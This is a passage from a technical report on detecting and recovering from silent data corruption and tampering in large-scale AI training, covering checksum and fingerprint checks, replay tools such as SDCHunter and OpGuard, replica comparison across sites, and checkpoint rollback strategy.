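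The identity holds less exactly at very low precision. *FLAMIA* (2026), which presents an attention method for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, notes that the weights may not add up to 1 after conversion to a format with fewer digits. For example, rounding weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 to the nearest eighth gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.375, which add up to 0.875. A check on such a system would need a larger tolerance, so it would miss more small errors.

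### Fingerprints of repeated calculations

The third check uses calculations that training already performs twice. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results after the forward pass and recomputes them in the backward pass, a technique called activation recomputation. On a healthy GPU with deterministic software, the two results are bitwise equal.

AEGIS reduces each result to a short fingerprint by combining its values with an operation called XOR. Each bit of the fingerprint is 1 if an odd number of the values have a 1 in that position. For example, the values 1011, 0110 and 1100 give the fingerprint 0001. A single flipped bit always changes the fingerprint, but two flips in the same position of different values cancel out.

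AEGIS fingerprints only the last operation in each repeated chain, because an error in an earlier operation normally changes the final result too. This check covers operations that matrix checksums do not cover, such as normalization. It also covers the attention scores that FlashAttention computes twice.

The check can also reveal memory faults. In one case, a GPU saved a 32-bit number during the forward pass, and one bit had changed by the time the backward pass read it. The memory's error-correcting code reported no error. Zheng and colleagues had ruled out protected memory as a source of the faults they studied, but this case suggests that the protection sometimes fails.

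Fingerprints work only where the software repeats a calculation, so a run that keeps most of its intermediate results has fewer pairs to compare and depends more on the other two checks.

### Results from 35 million GPU-hours

Lei and colleagues used AEGIS in ByteDance training jobs totaling 35 million GPU-hours. It detected 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible training failure, such as a loss of NaN. The other 15 could have gone unnoticed without the checks.

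Incidents occurred on average once per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about once every eight days for a job with 10,000 GPUs. The number of incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second, as engineers removed faulty GPUs. However, these counts are small. If incidents were independent and equally likely in both halves, there would still be about a 5% chance that 13 or more of the 18 would occur in the first half.

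Fingerprints detected 12 of the incidents, while checksums and related warnings detected six. Fingerprints covered more kinds of operations, and AEGIS ran the checksums on only a sample of operations to save time, so the difference does not mean that fingerprints are twice as sensitive.

Sampling kept the overhead at 0.86%. In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs without sampling, checking rows slowed training by 1.6% on average. Checking both rows and columns, which also covers the gradients of the weights, slowed it by 2.35%. Over the whole deployment, the 0.86% overhead amounts to about 300,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 17,000 per incident, which is what a 10,000-GPU job uses in 1.7 hours.

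All the detected faults were permanent defects that engineers could reproduce on the same GPU, although the time between errors ranged from seconds to days. AEGIS also caught a software bug that wrote data to the wrong place in memory. Bitwise comparison alone cannot distinguish such a bug from a hardware fault.

### Missed faults and warnings

Lei and colleagues looked for faulty GPUs that AEGIS had missed by investigating unexpected crashes and NaNs and by periodically replaying training tasks to compare the losses. They found one, which had caused an error outside the main layers of the model, where AEGIS had no checks.

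The true number of faults is unknown, so one known miss does not mean that AEGIS detected 95% of them. A GPU that makes one error every few days could easily pass a short replay, and a small error outside the protected operations might never cause a crash.

AEGIS also warns about errors it has not confirmed. At the end of each step, it compares the checksum differences for the same operation across data-parallel replicas. It warns if one replica's difference is far larger than the 90th percentile, for example a million times larger. This could reveal a GPU that repeats the same wrong result and therefore passes the confirmation test.

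There were 21 such warnings:

| Source of the warnings | Number |
|---|---|
| GPUs with faults that engineers could reproduce | 11 |
| One suspicious GPU, repeatedly over a month, with no fault that offline tests could reproduce | 6 |
| Different GPUs during the model's warm-up phase | 3 |
| No explanation given | 1 |

The three warnings during warm-up were probably false alarms caused by unusual values early in training. Between 52% and 86% of the warnings were therefore real, depending on whether the suspicious GPU was faulty and what caused the unexplained warning. That share is far higher than for typical gradient-norm alarms, but the threshold was so high that smaller errors would not have triggered a warning.

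### Comparison with vendor diagnostics

Cloud operators usually look for defective GPUs with the manufacturer's test programs. NVIDIA's *Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD)* describes tests of a GPU's arithmetic, data transfers and memory. NVIDIA's *Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD) Plugin* explains that operators must not run these tests on a GPU that is doing other work, because the tests can take over the hardware.

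Stopping a large job to run such tests uses a lot of GPU time. Lei and colleagues report that finding a single faulty GPU can take more than eight hours. Testing 10,000 GPUs for eight hours would use 80,000 GPU-hours, and four such tests would use more than AEGIS did over its whole deployment.

Offline tests can also miss faults that depend on particular values. When Lei and colleagues scaled the inputs to a faulty matrix product up and down, errors appeared only in certain numerical ranges. Testing every possible value is impractical, and faults also depend on voltage, frequency, temperature and the chip's age (Meta, 2025). A device may start failing only after months of use, but many defects are present from the beginning. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Govindaraju and Liu (2025) say that at least 10 times as many defective chips pass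 factory tests as the industry's targets allow.

A fault can disappear temporarily after a test has found it. One ByteDance GPU failed a memory test but passed every offline test right after a reboot. A month later, AEGIS detected an error on it, and the offline test found the original fault again.

Lei and colleagues compared AEGIS with the vendor's tests on eight machines that had shown silent data corruption. They ran the training task 10 times on each machine because the faults were intermittent. AEGIS detected all eight machines, while the vendor's tests detected two. Three machines triggered only one of AEGIS's four checks (matrix checksums, the attention identity, and two kinds of fingerprint), so removing any check could leave some faults undetected.

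An earlier ByteDance study found that vendor tests detected about 70% of faulty GPUs. At that rate, the chance of detecting two or fewer of the eight here would be only about 1%. Lei and colleagues explain the difference by noting that these eight had already passed the tests ByteDance runs on all GPUs before using them for training.

For example, suppose a company receives 100 defective GPUs. A vendor test finds 70, which the company removes, and the other 30 enter the cluster. If a second round of the test finds a quarter of those 30, the test appears to detect only 25% of defects, even though the two rounds together have found 77 or 78 of the original 100.

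The sample also favored AEGIS. All eight machines had already shown errors during training, and AEGIS had found at least some of them, so the sample excluded machines whose errors had gone unnoticed. The comparison shows that AEGIS can find faults that offline tests miss, which gives operators good reason to use both, but it doesn't show what share of all faults each method finds.

### LongCat's repeated attention gradients

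Meituan checks attention more directly when training its LongCat models. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model with 560 billion weights on tens of thousands of accelerators. At adjustable intervals, each accelerator repeats the backward pass of attention and compares the two results bit for bit.

Meituan chose this operation because it was the most sensitive to silent corruption, which Meituan's engineers attribute to the operation's mix of matrix and vector arithmetic. The check covers the gradients of the queries, keys and values, so it can catch errors that the identity in AEGIS misses. It requires extra computation, but the software schedules it in otherwise idle phases. Like the confirmation in AEGIS, it can miss constant defects.

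The engineers also had to make attention deterministic. Their new kernel was 95% as fast as the nondeterministic version and 1.6 times as fast as the original deterministic one. They do not report how many faults the check found, so its success cannot be compared with that of AEGIS.

Meituan's tests also show why small errors in individual operations matter. Using different software for the same operation changed the training loss by only 0.0001 to 0.001, too little to trigger a loss alarm, but some benchmark scores differed by more than 5 percentage points.

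### Google's self-tests and replay units

Google builds some of its checks into the chip. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes two such features of Ironwood, a TPU that Google introduced in 2025. Earlier TPUs relied on software for these checks.

The first feature is a self-test engine inside the matrix unit. It runs test patterns in the factory, before the chip enters service, and later during operation to find new defects. Like other diagnostics, it can miss a fault that appears only with particular training data.

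The second feature repeats real calculations in the vector unit, which handles operations such as softmax and normalization. An Ironwood instruction has several slots for operations that run at the same time, and programs often leave some slots empty. The replay unit picks instructions at random and uses the empty slots to repeat some of their operations. This does not change the program's results or require programmers to modify their code.

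The vector unit has many parallel lanes, each with its own arithmetic circuits. The replay unit repeats the work of odd-numbered lanes on even-numbered ones. If one lane always adds incorrectly, its neighbor is likely to give a different answer, so this method can catch constant defects that repeating the work on the same circuits would miss. It could still miss a design flaw that affects both lanes.

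According to Jouppi and colleagues, the replay unit does not slow the chip down and uses negligible power. Google runs it across its production systems, where it has found defective chips that every other test missed. Jouppi and colleagues do not say how many defective chips it found or how often it raises a false alarm. The replay unit does not cover the matrix unit, which does most of the arithmetic in training.

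### Communication and tampering

Lei and colleagues observed no corruption from communication between GPUs, but AEGIS does not check messages or gradient sums. They would have detected an error in either only if it appeared in one of the periodic replays or caused an unexpected failure.

The result is even weaker evidence about tampering, because ordinary link checks do not stop deliberate changes. The number of accidental faults in a company's own clusters also does not indicate how often someone will attack a training run.

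A tamperer can change a gradient after the checks have finished. In the earlier example with four replicas, suppose replica 3 correctly computes a gradient of 3. Its matrix checksums are right, its repeated calculations match, and its attention gradients satisfy the identity. If someone then changes the gradient to 43 before the all-reduce, these checks won't catch it because they don't run again.

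Someone could also change the training data before the step begins. The accelerator would then compute the correct gradient for the wrong data, and repeating the calculation would give the same result. To detect this, an auditor needs an independent record of which data the site should have used.

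## Production results from repeating steps and comparing replicas

Checks inside an accelerator cover only certain operations, so companies that train large models also compare replicas that should be identical and repeat whole training steps when something looks wrong. Their published results concern hardware faults and software bugs, not tampering.

### Copies that drifted apart in BLOOM

BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion weights. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* describes how its developers trained it in 2022 on 384 A100 GPUs over about three and a half months. They used tensor parallelism to split most layers across several GPUs. LayerNorm, which rescales the numbers passing through the model, is one of the layers too small to be worth splitting, so each GPU in a tensor-parallel group keeps its own copy of the LayerNorm weights. These copies should always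 be equal.

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains how copies of the LayerNorm weights on different GPUs drifted apart during BLOOM's training. The optimizer, from the distributed training library DeepSpeed, had a bug in its gradient clipping. For layers that were not split across GPUs, it clipped the gradient only on the first GPU. For example, if the gradient norm is 2 and the limit is 1, the first GPU halves its LayerNorm gradient while the others use theirs unchanged. If a weight's gradient is 0.4 before clipping, an optimizer that subtracts 0.1 times the gradient would subtract 0.02 on the first GPU and 0.04 on the others.

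The bug caused no crash and no visible change in the loss. The developers discovered it after 10 days, while investigating a different error, and took roughly another 9 to 12 days to diagnose and fix it. Without that investigation, they might not have noticed the bug until they merged the parts of the model into a single file for release. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model. Merging the mismatched copies raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

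Comparing data-parallel replicas would not have revealed the problem. Every replica ran the same faulty code, so the weights on the first GPU in one replica still matched those on the first GPU in the others. In the reproduction, the weights differed only between GPUs in the same tensor-parallel group.

### Finding rules that training should obey

Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that automatically finds rules, called invariants, such as "these copies must be equal." It records a few short training runs that work correctly and looks for rules that hold in them. For example, an optimizer step should change the weights, and certain functions should run in a fixed order. TrainCheck then tests these invariants during a new run.

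It is difficult to know when a rule applies. With tensor parallelism, most weights should differ between GPUs, because each GPU holds a different part of a layer. In the sample runs, the rule that weights are equal across GPUs failed 38 times for every time it held. TrainCheck looks for a property that separates cases where a rule holds from cases where it fails, and discards the rule if it finds none. Here it found that weights match across the GPUs if the software has marked them as unsplit. TrainCheck needed only a run on two GPUs to learn this.

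TrainCheck compares hashes of the weights, so even a difference of 10^−8 in one value violates the rule. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the BLOOM error, TrainCheck detected it at the third training step, one step after clipping first took effect.

TrainCheck caught 18 of the 20 real errors it was tested on, each within one step of its cause. Alarms based on loss, accuracy and gradient norm caught only two, in which the model had stopped learning altogether. TrainCheck missed a bug that ended training too early and another that damaged saved checkpoints, because neither affected the training steps.

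Most of the 20 errors were software bugs, although one came from a faulty driver that lost data sent between GPUs. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many defective chips TrainCheck would catch. A chip that computes a wrong local gradient can still leave every copy of the model identical and every function call in the expected order.

TrainCheck's false-positive rate on programs without known bugs was below 2% when it had learned from five or six similar programs. Checking 100 invariants usually slowed training by less than 2%, but very small models took up to 1.6 times as long per step. TrainCheck works only on Python code, so it cannot check what happens inside a GPU kernel.

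### Immediate replay at Google

Google's engineers have used replay mainly to find hardware faults. In *Gemini* (2023), the report on the company's first Gemini models, they expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. They used deterministic replay to isolate wrong computations, ran test programs on idle machines, and kept spare machines ready to replace faulty ones.

According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), finding a faulty machine on these earlier runs could still take many hours. Training stopped while engineers searched, and they then had to repeat many steps that might have been corrupted. For Gemini 2.5, the software immediately repeated any step whose metrics looked suspicious. It also compared checksums of each chip's intermediate results to find where an error began. The software identified chips with intermittent faults within a few minutes of their first errors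 and quickly removed those chips from the run.

The software replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed real hardware corruption. In a run of 100,000 steps, that would be 250 replays and 15 confirmed cases. The other 235 would be false alarms, together taking only about as much computation as 235 ordinary steps. By comparison, replays and rollbacks for debugging the model were about 4.5% of all computed steps.

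The 6% figure does not measure what share of corrupted steps Google caught, because the software did not repeat a step if corruption left its metrics looking normal.

If the software has kept checksums from the first attempt, a replay can reveal an intermittent fault even if the fault does not happen again, because the correct second result differs from the wrong first one. As with AEGIS, a constant fault may go unnoticed unless a different chip repeats the work.

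Meta has reported a similar frequency of corruption. tianpan.co's *silent data corruption meets stochastic software* (2026) cites six detected incidents among the 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 GPUs. That is one incident every nine days, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, compared with the one per 1.9 million that AEGIS found at ByteDance. The difference may come from the hardware, but Meta may also have missed faults that AEGIS would have caught.

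### Locating a fault by grouping machines

After an alarm, engineers may have to find one defective GPU among thousands. They could divide the machines into two halves, replay the same steps on both and search the half that gives the wrong result. Narrowing 1,024 machines to one this way takes 10 rounds. The fault has to appear in every round, so if it has a 50% chance of appearing each time, the search has a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding.

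Grouping the machines in two different ways takes fewer rounds. The 1,024 machines can be treated as a grid of 32 rows and 32 columns. In the first round, each row runs the same training steps as a separate small cluster, and one row gives a different result. In the second round, each column does the same. The faulty machine is where the row and column with different results cross. The fault has to appear only twice, which raises the chance of success to one in four, but each row and column must have enough memory to train the model.

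Finding a faulty GPU by replaying training steps still takes a lot of computation when faults are rare and engineers rely on the loss to detect them. For an existing replay method, Zheng and colleagues estimated that finding the GPU takes 2.9% as much computation as the whole training run if a fault visibly changes the loss in 1% of steps. At 0.01% of steps, it takes about 290%, or nearly three full runs.

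### How SDCHunter works

SDCHunter, which Zheng and colleagues built at ByteDance, compares intermediate results instead of waiting for the loss to change. It uses the original run's model, checkpoint, data and kernels because many defective GPUs fail only under those conditions. The search has two phases.

The first phase finds the faulty replica. Suppose a run has eight data-parallel replicas, each with four pipeline stages. SDCHunter puts replicas 1 to 4 in one half and replicas 5 to 8 in the other. Both halves start from the same checkpoint and process the same batches, so replica 1 does the same work as replica 5, replica 2 does the same work as replica 6, and so on.

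At each boundary between pipeline stages, the software hashes the numbers that one stage sends to the next. Suppose that in the forward pass, replicas 2 and 6 match after the first two stages but not after the third. One of them has made an error in stage 3. SDCHunter needs to find this earliest mismatch because errors spread. Their outputs from stage 4 will also differ, since one replica's stage 4 receives wrong numbers, and the next all-reduce can spread the error to the other replicas in that half.

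If replicas 2 and 6 disagree, SDCHunter runs a third copy on spare, healthy machines to find out which is wrong. If the third result matches replica 2's, the fault is in replica 6. SDCHunter then removes replica 6's machines and restarts training on the others from an earlier checkpoint.

The second phase finds the faulty GPU while training continues elsewhere. SDCHunter repeats the problematic step on the suspicious replica and a healthy one, and compares their hashes layer by layer. The first difference identifies the kernel that produced the wrong result and the GPU that ran it. Engineers then test the GPU with the manufacturer's tools. If it passes, they repeatedly replay the workload that raised the alarm until they can reproduce the error.

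SDCHunter starts with a coarse search because detailed checks are slow.

| Where the software computes hashes | Added time | What it can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Where GPUs exchange data | 4.3% | The faulty GPU |
| After each layer | 36.6% | The faulty GPU and, in part, the kernel |
| After each kernel | 683.9% | The faulty GPU, the kernel and the wrong result |

Detailed checks can also hide a fault. Heavy monitoring reduced the error rate on two of the defective GPUs, as Ma and colleagues had seen on one of their machines.

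### What SDCHunter found

By the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper, SDCHunter had identified 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Some gave a wrong result in every replay, while the rarest fault appeared on average once in 100 million replays. Repeating a one-second task 100 million times would take about three years, so engineers can confirm such a fault only by repeating a very short part of the work or by using many GPUs.

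In production, the first phase replayed fewer than 100 steps, and training resumed within an hour. Finding and confirming the faulty GPU took less than another hour. Before ByteDance used SDCHunter, this took several days.

In tests with models of 50 and 150 billion weights on 128 and 512 GPUs, SDCHunter added between 1.1% and 3.9% to the running time. Even so, using it throughout training would be impractical, because the two halves of the cluster do the same work, which would roughly halve training speed. Using it for 100 steps adds little time.

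SDCHunter caught 91% of injected faults, on average three steps after they occurred. Alarms on the loss and gradient norm caught far fewer, and much later.

In a second test, SDCHunter detected all the confirmed defective GPUs from production, while three kinds of offline stress test detected between 20% and 37.5%. The other methods' results are all multiples of 2.5%, which fits a sample of 40 GPUs, the same number that SDCHunter had found. Its 100% score may therefore reflect how the engineers selected the sample, but the stress tests still missed most of these GPUs.

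Testing GPUs only when they arrive would also miss many defects. About a quarter of the defects appeared before ByteDance put the GPUs into service and another quarter within the first two months. Roughly 40% appeared after about a year. Once a GPU began making errors, its error rate usually rose.

### OpGuard's search for the first difference

ByteDance uses SDCHunter together with OpGuard, which finds the first operation where two training runs differ. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool mainly as a way to find software bugs, but the same comparison can reveal hardware faults.

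Engineers choose a suspicious run and a reference run. The reference may use an older version of the software or different settings, but both runs start from the same checkpoint and use the same data and random seeds. OpGuard first runs each version for a few steps to find operations that both perform, such as attention or layer normalization. It ignores smaller internal operations because different software versions can combine or reorder them without changing the model's calculations.

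During the replay, OpGuard computes a short XOR fingerprint of the inputs and outputs of each shared operation. It then aligns the records from the two runs, finds the first difference, and confirms it by comparing the full values. Engineers can start their search at that point because everything before it is the same in both runs.

In one run on about 1,000 GPUs, the gradient norm triggered an alarm after more than 3,000 steps. Developers spent five days changing settings and replacing kernels without finding the cause. With OpGuard, they found it in 15 minutes. A PyTorch kernel had contained a race condition for seven years, which made its result depend on which parallel task finished first. The bug affected the gradient of the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. At the first step that differed, the loss had changed by only 0.00001.

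In another case, a hardware fault produced a single wrong bit, which sent a token to the wrong expert in a mixture-of-experts model. About 30 operations later, the program detected that two arrays had incompatible sizes. Because the code at that point was correct, the problem looked like a software bug somewhere else. Engineers had spent 14 days on it, but with OpGuard they found the cause in 30 minutes.

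For 11 problems with reliable records, diagnosis had taken between four hours and 14 days without OpGuard and took 5 to 30 minutes with it. The OpGuard times are engineers' estimates and include reading and confirming its result, but not running the two replays.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how much OpGuard depends on exact comparison. The table shows how often weaker versions found the same first operation as the full system in 20 production problems.

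| Version of OpGuard | Problems located exactly |
|---|---|
| Full system | 20 |
| Fingerprints that use a simple sum instead of XOR | 14 |
| No determinism controls, differences up to 10^−5 allowed | 10 |
| No determinism controls, differences up to 10^−3 allowed | 7 |
| Only 40 manually chosen checkpoints within the step | 2 |

OpGuard's full checks increase running time by about 80–95%. Its default mode skips some operations that rarely cause problems and adds 25–45%. A third mode, which runs continuously during training and checks only some of the data that machines exchange, adds about 1%.

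The continuous mode has found 21 machines with silent data corruption, all of which had passed the vendors' health checks. Engineers confirmed each one with further tests. These machines may contain some of the 40 GPUs that SDCHunter found, so adding the two numbers could double-count some cases.

### Faults that replay can miss

SDCHunter starts only after an alarm, such as a loss spike or an unexplained crash. Most incidents AEGIS detected caused no visible failure, so they would probably not have prompted a replay.

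After an alarm, SDCHunter compares two new runs, so it can detect the fault only if the GPU makes another error during them, which may not happen. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one error in 100 replayed steps, assuming errors are independent and equally likely at each step.

| Share of steps with an error | Chance of seeing one in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% |
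| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

Keeping hashes from the original run would help with rare faults, because a healthy machine could repeat the suspicious step once and compare its result with those hashes, even if the defective GPU never made another error. Based on the measurements above, computing hashes where GPUs exchange data would probably slow training by about 4%. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining the hash calculation with sending and receiving data, which could nearly eliminate the slowdown from continuous checking.

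A clean replay on part of a cluster does not show that the whole cluster is healthy, because the replay may have left out the faulty machine. Zhou and colleagues describe a failure that appeared in a run on 1,024 machines but disappeared when engineers replayed the run on 512 of them, because the defective machine was not among the 512.

Comparison also fails if every replica produces the same error. Zheng and colleagues consider this unlikely for defective GPUs. If it did happen, SDCHunter would have to use machines known to be healthy and the vendor's tests. Software bugs are a more likely cause of identical errors, as BLOOM showed.

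### Comparing replicas at different sites

Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, across several data centers. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told the news outlet DCD that this allowed a larger cluster and protected training against problems such as a power failure at one site. Because each superpod held a full replica, one site could in principle repeat the work of a replica at another.

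Sending the inputs for such a replay is easy if both sites already have the same weights, because a batch of 524,288 tokens is only about 2 MB. If one site first needs a checkpoint, there is much more to send. A full BLOOM checkpoint, including the optimizer state, is 2.3 TB, according to Hugging Face. Sending it would take about three minutes at 100 gigabits per second or half an hour at 10.

The network between the sites does not affect the first local gradient after the restart, because each site computes that gradient before communicating with the other. Later steps match only if the sites also add the gradients in the same order.

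Using different sites makes some shared faults less likely, because a cooling problem or a bad batch of chips at one site won't necessarily affect another. Using different sites does not protect against software bugs like BLOOM's.

Once a third result or a trusted recomputation has shown which site produced the wrong result, the operators should look for the defective machine within that site. If a run uses only two sites of equal size, disconnecting one because of a single bad GPU would remove half the computing power.

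With DiLoCo, a site that checks another has to go back to the weights from the start of the round and repeat all the other site's local steps. It therefore has to pause its own training or use spare machines.

Replay after an alarm is a weak defense against tampering. A site that knows a replay has started can compute everything correctly until the check ends, so that its new results match those from the other sites, and then resume sending false gradients. The other sites therefore have to check hashes that it committed to during the original step.

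A majority vote also lets a tamperer who controls two of three sites make them agree on a false result and have the honest site removed. A trusted auditor should therefore repeat the disputed step before the operators exclude a site.

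## How far back to roll the model after a detection

Removing a faulty machine prevents new errors but leaves the old ones in the model. Every step after the first corrupted update started from wrong weights, so subtracting that update later does not undo its effects. Operators have to return to a checkpoint saved before that update and repeat the steps since then. Production records of these rollbacks cover hardware faults and ordinary training instability, not tampering.

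### Choosing the restart point

The run has to restart from a checkpoint saved before the first corrupted update. Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 250 steps, a GPU corrupts update 10,180, and the loss alarm goes off at step 10,307. That delay of 127 steps was the average for loss alarms in ByteDance's tests. The checkpoint from step 10,250 predates the alarm, but it contains the error, which happened 70 steps earlier. The run therefore has to restart from step 10,000 and repeat 307 steps, 180 from the gap between the checkpoint and the error and 127 from the detection delay.

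In general, a run loses the detection delay plus up to one checkpoint interval. Saving checkpoints more often reduces only the second part.

Operators also have to keep checkpoints for longer than the longest plausible detection delay. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a common compromise. The software saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and deleted older ones over time, but usually kept one every 5,000 steps. If an error is older than the recent checkpoints, the run has to restart from one of the widely spaced ones and can lose up to 5,000 steps on top of those trained since the error.

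### How often to save and verify

Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but reduces the work repeated after an error, and the best interval balances the two. *Coping with silent errors in HPC applications* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2016) derives this interval for silent errors on supercomputers. In its model, the software computes for a time W, runs a check that takes time V and, if the check passes, saves a checkpoint in time C. The average time between errors, M, is much longer than W, V or C.

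For each unit of useful work, saving and checking take (C + V)/W. An interval contains an error with a probability of about W/M. The check finds the error only at the end, so the software has to repeat the whole interval, which adds W/M per unit of work on average. The total overhead is therefore about

(C + V)/W + W/M.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives (C + V)/W² = 1/M, so the best interval is

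W = √((C + V)M).

The older formula for crashes is W = √(2CM). It has no V because detecting a crash requires no check. The factor of 2 appears because a crash stops the run immediately, on average halfway through an interval, so the average loss is only W/2.

Suppose C + V is 60 seconds and silent errors occur once every two weeks, or 1,209,600 seconds. The best interval is then about 8,500 seconds, or 2.4 hours, with an overhead of 1.4%. Halving or doubling the interval raises the overhead only to 1.8%.

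Crashes usually require more frequent checkpoints. Meta's Llama 3 run was interrupted about every 2.8 hours. At that rate, the crash formula gives an interval of 18 minutes if saving takes 60 seconds. Such a run would save about eight checkpoints for each one it verifies. The unverified ones are good enough for restarting after a crash, as long as the software doesn't delete the last verified checkpoint.

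### How many checkpoints to keep

A longer detection delay doesn't change the best checkpoint interval, because it adds the same amount of lost time to every error whatever the interval is. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) proves this and corrects an earlier formula that made the interval depend on the delay. The delay does affect the chance that every stored checkpoint is corrupted, in which case the job has to restart from the beginning.

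They calculated this risk for a ten-day job on a supercomputer with an error every 8.8 hours, an average detection delay of 18 minutes and room for three checkpoints. If saving a checkpoint takes 10 minutes, the best interval between checkpoints is about 100 minutes and the risk is 0.04%. If saving takes one minute, the best interval falls below 35 minutes and the risk rises to about 50%, because the three checkpoints cover a much shorter period. Lengthening the interval to 111 minutes reduces the risk to 0.01% but raises the share of time lost to saving and repeated work from 9.6% to 15%.

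Snapshots in a machine's main memory have the same problem. Saving them is faster than writing to disk, and although a crash can destroy them, a silent error in a computation leaves them intact. But three snapshots taken ten minutes apart reach back at most half an hour. If each step takes 10 seconds, that is 180 steps, not much more than the average delay of the loss alarm at ByteDance. The software should therefore copy some snapshots to permanent storage before overwriting them.

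### If the check can miss errors

The formula for silent errors assumes a quick check that catches every error, and training has no such check. Comparing replicas is quick but misses errors that occur before the all-reduce. Replaying every step catches those errors but takes as long as the training itself, so the checking time V grows with the amount of work W being checked, and the overhead exceeds 100%.

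Benoit, Herault and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors*, study a check that can miss an error at first but always catches it within D steps, as its effects grow. If the software runs the check and saves a checkpoint every L steps, it has to keep

k = ⌈(D − 1)/L⌉ + 1

checkpoints, where the brackets mean rounding up. After a failed check, it has to return to the oldest of them.

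For example, if D is 500 and L is 250, the software needs three checkpoints. As it trains towards step 1,000, it holds those from steps 250, 500 and 750. If the check at step 1,000 passes, no error occurred in the first 500 steps, so the checkpoint from step 500 is verified and the software can overwrite the one from step 250. If the check fails, the error may have occurred as early as step 252 without the check at step 750 detecting it, so only the checkpoint from step 250 is certain to be clean.

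Benoit and colleagues simulated jobs of 100,000 steps. When errors were rare, keeping two checkpoints far apart worked best, and the jobs finished in about half the time of a method that runs everything twice. When errors were frequent, shorter intervals were better. In one case, with errors in 0.86% of steps and D = 70, the best plan kept six checkpoints, 14 steps apart, and took 2.7 times as long as an error-free run, while intervals of about 70 steps took four times as long. The longest delay affected these results much more than the chance of catching an error immediately.

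There is no known limit on the delay between a fault and a loss alarm, since some faults never change the loss noticeably. The simulations also assumed no false alarms, but most loss and gradient-norm alarms in training are false. Operators who rely on these alarms therefore cannot be sure that any stored checkpoint is clean.

Quick checks can still shorten the delay for the errors they catch. *Assessing the Impact of Partial Verifications Against Silent Data Corruptions* (Cavelan, Raina and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with an error every 8.8 hours, 10-minute checkpoints and five-minute complete checks. Adding five 30-second checks between checkpoints, each of which catches 80% of errors, lowers the overhead from 33.8% to 28.6%. The reduction is much smaller when errors are rare. For the training run with one error every two weeks, the paper's formula gives an overhead of 1.4% without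 quick checks and 1.2% with three-second checks that also catch 80% of errors.

### Polluted checkpoints at ByteDance

Zheng and colleagues estimated how many checkpoints a defective GPU corrupts before engineers notice the fault. Their estimates depend on how often the fault visibly changes the loss.

| Share of steps with a visible change in loss | Expected steps until it appears | Polluted checkpoints | Retraining, as a share of the whole run |
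|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 1 | At most 1 | 0.011% |
| 10% | About 10 | At most 1 | 0.020% |
| 1% | About 100 | About 1 | 0.110% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | At least 1 | 1.510% |
| 0.01% | About 10,000 | At least 10 | 1.510% |

The first three rows fit the rule that a run loses the delay plus part of an interval. Each extra step of delay adds 0.001% of the run, as it would in a run of 100,000 steps, on top of a fixed loss of about 10 steps. The last row does not fit, because a delay of 10,000 steps should lose about 10% of such a run, but the table lists the same 1.51% as for a delay of 1,000 steps. Zheng and colleagues call their estimates optimistic and say the real overhead was much higher.

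In all five cases, the estimate for retraining is lower than the one for finding the defective GPU by older replay methods.

### Rewinding after loss spikes

Most published records of rollbacks concern loss spikes that the developers did not trace to hardware. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on adjusting batch sizes during training, describes how Google dealt with about 20 spikes in 2022 while training PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights. Engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it.

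Rewinding 100 steps is enough only if the cause is recent. Loss alarms at ByteDance came an average of 127 steps after the error, and with that delay the restarted run would already contain it. Skipping data is also the wrong remedy for a hardware fault, since a healthy GPU would have processed the same batch correctly. If engineers skip the batch, they don't replay it on other hardware to see whether the spike returns. Even if the spike returns, the cause may be an earlier hardware error that corrupted the checkpoint.

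Later developers have responded differently. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a run in which the developers continued through a narrow spike but went back to a checkpoint after a cluster of wide ones. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling language models, describes software that skips the affected update, returns its data to later batches at random and lowers the learning rate if the spike persists. These responses are reasonable for ordinary instability, but the width of a spike is a poor indicator of how much a hardware fault has changed the weights.

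*K2-Horizon* gives the most detailed record of choosing how far to rewind. Every 30 minutes, a monitor read the recent losses. If the loss stayed too high for 10 steps in a row, the monitor restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the first of those steps. This rule is based on when the loss became too high rather than when the cause began, and in several cases it did not go back far enough.

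Near step 199,555 of the largest model's first training phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from step 199,500, but in five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, the loss spiked there or within a few steps. The spike disappeared only after engineers went back to step 196,000. When another spike appeared near step 200,520, the software restarted from step 200,500 more than 40 times before going back to step 200,000 solved the problem. The developers had set no limit on such restarts so that repeated failures at one step would draw an engineer's attention to the checkpoint.

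Engineers rewound this model past its latest checkpoint 40 times, by up to 4,217 steps. The deepest rollback for the model with 7 billion weights was 22,124 steps. Each of these two maximum rollbacks was about 2% of the training phase in which it occurred. A run with similar problems would need to keep checkpoints for far longer than the 100 steps that were enough for PaLM.

### Damage in the optimizer state

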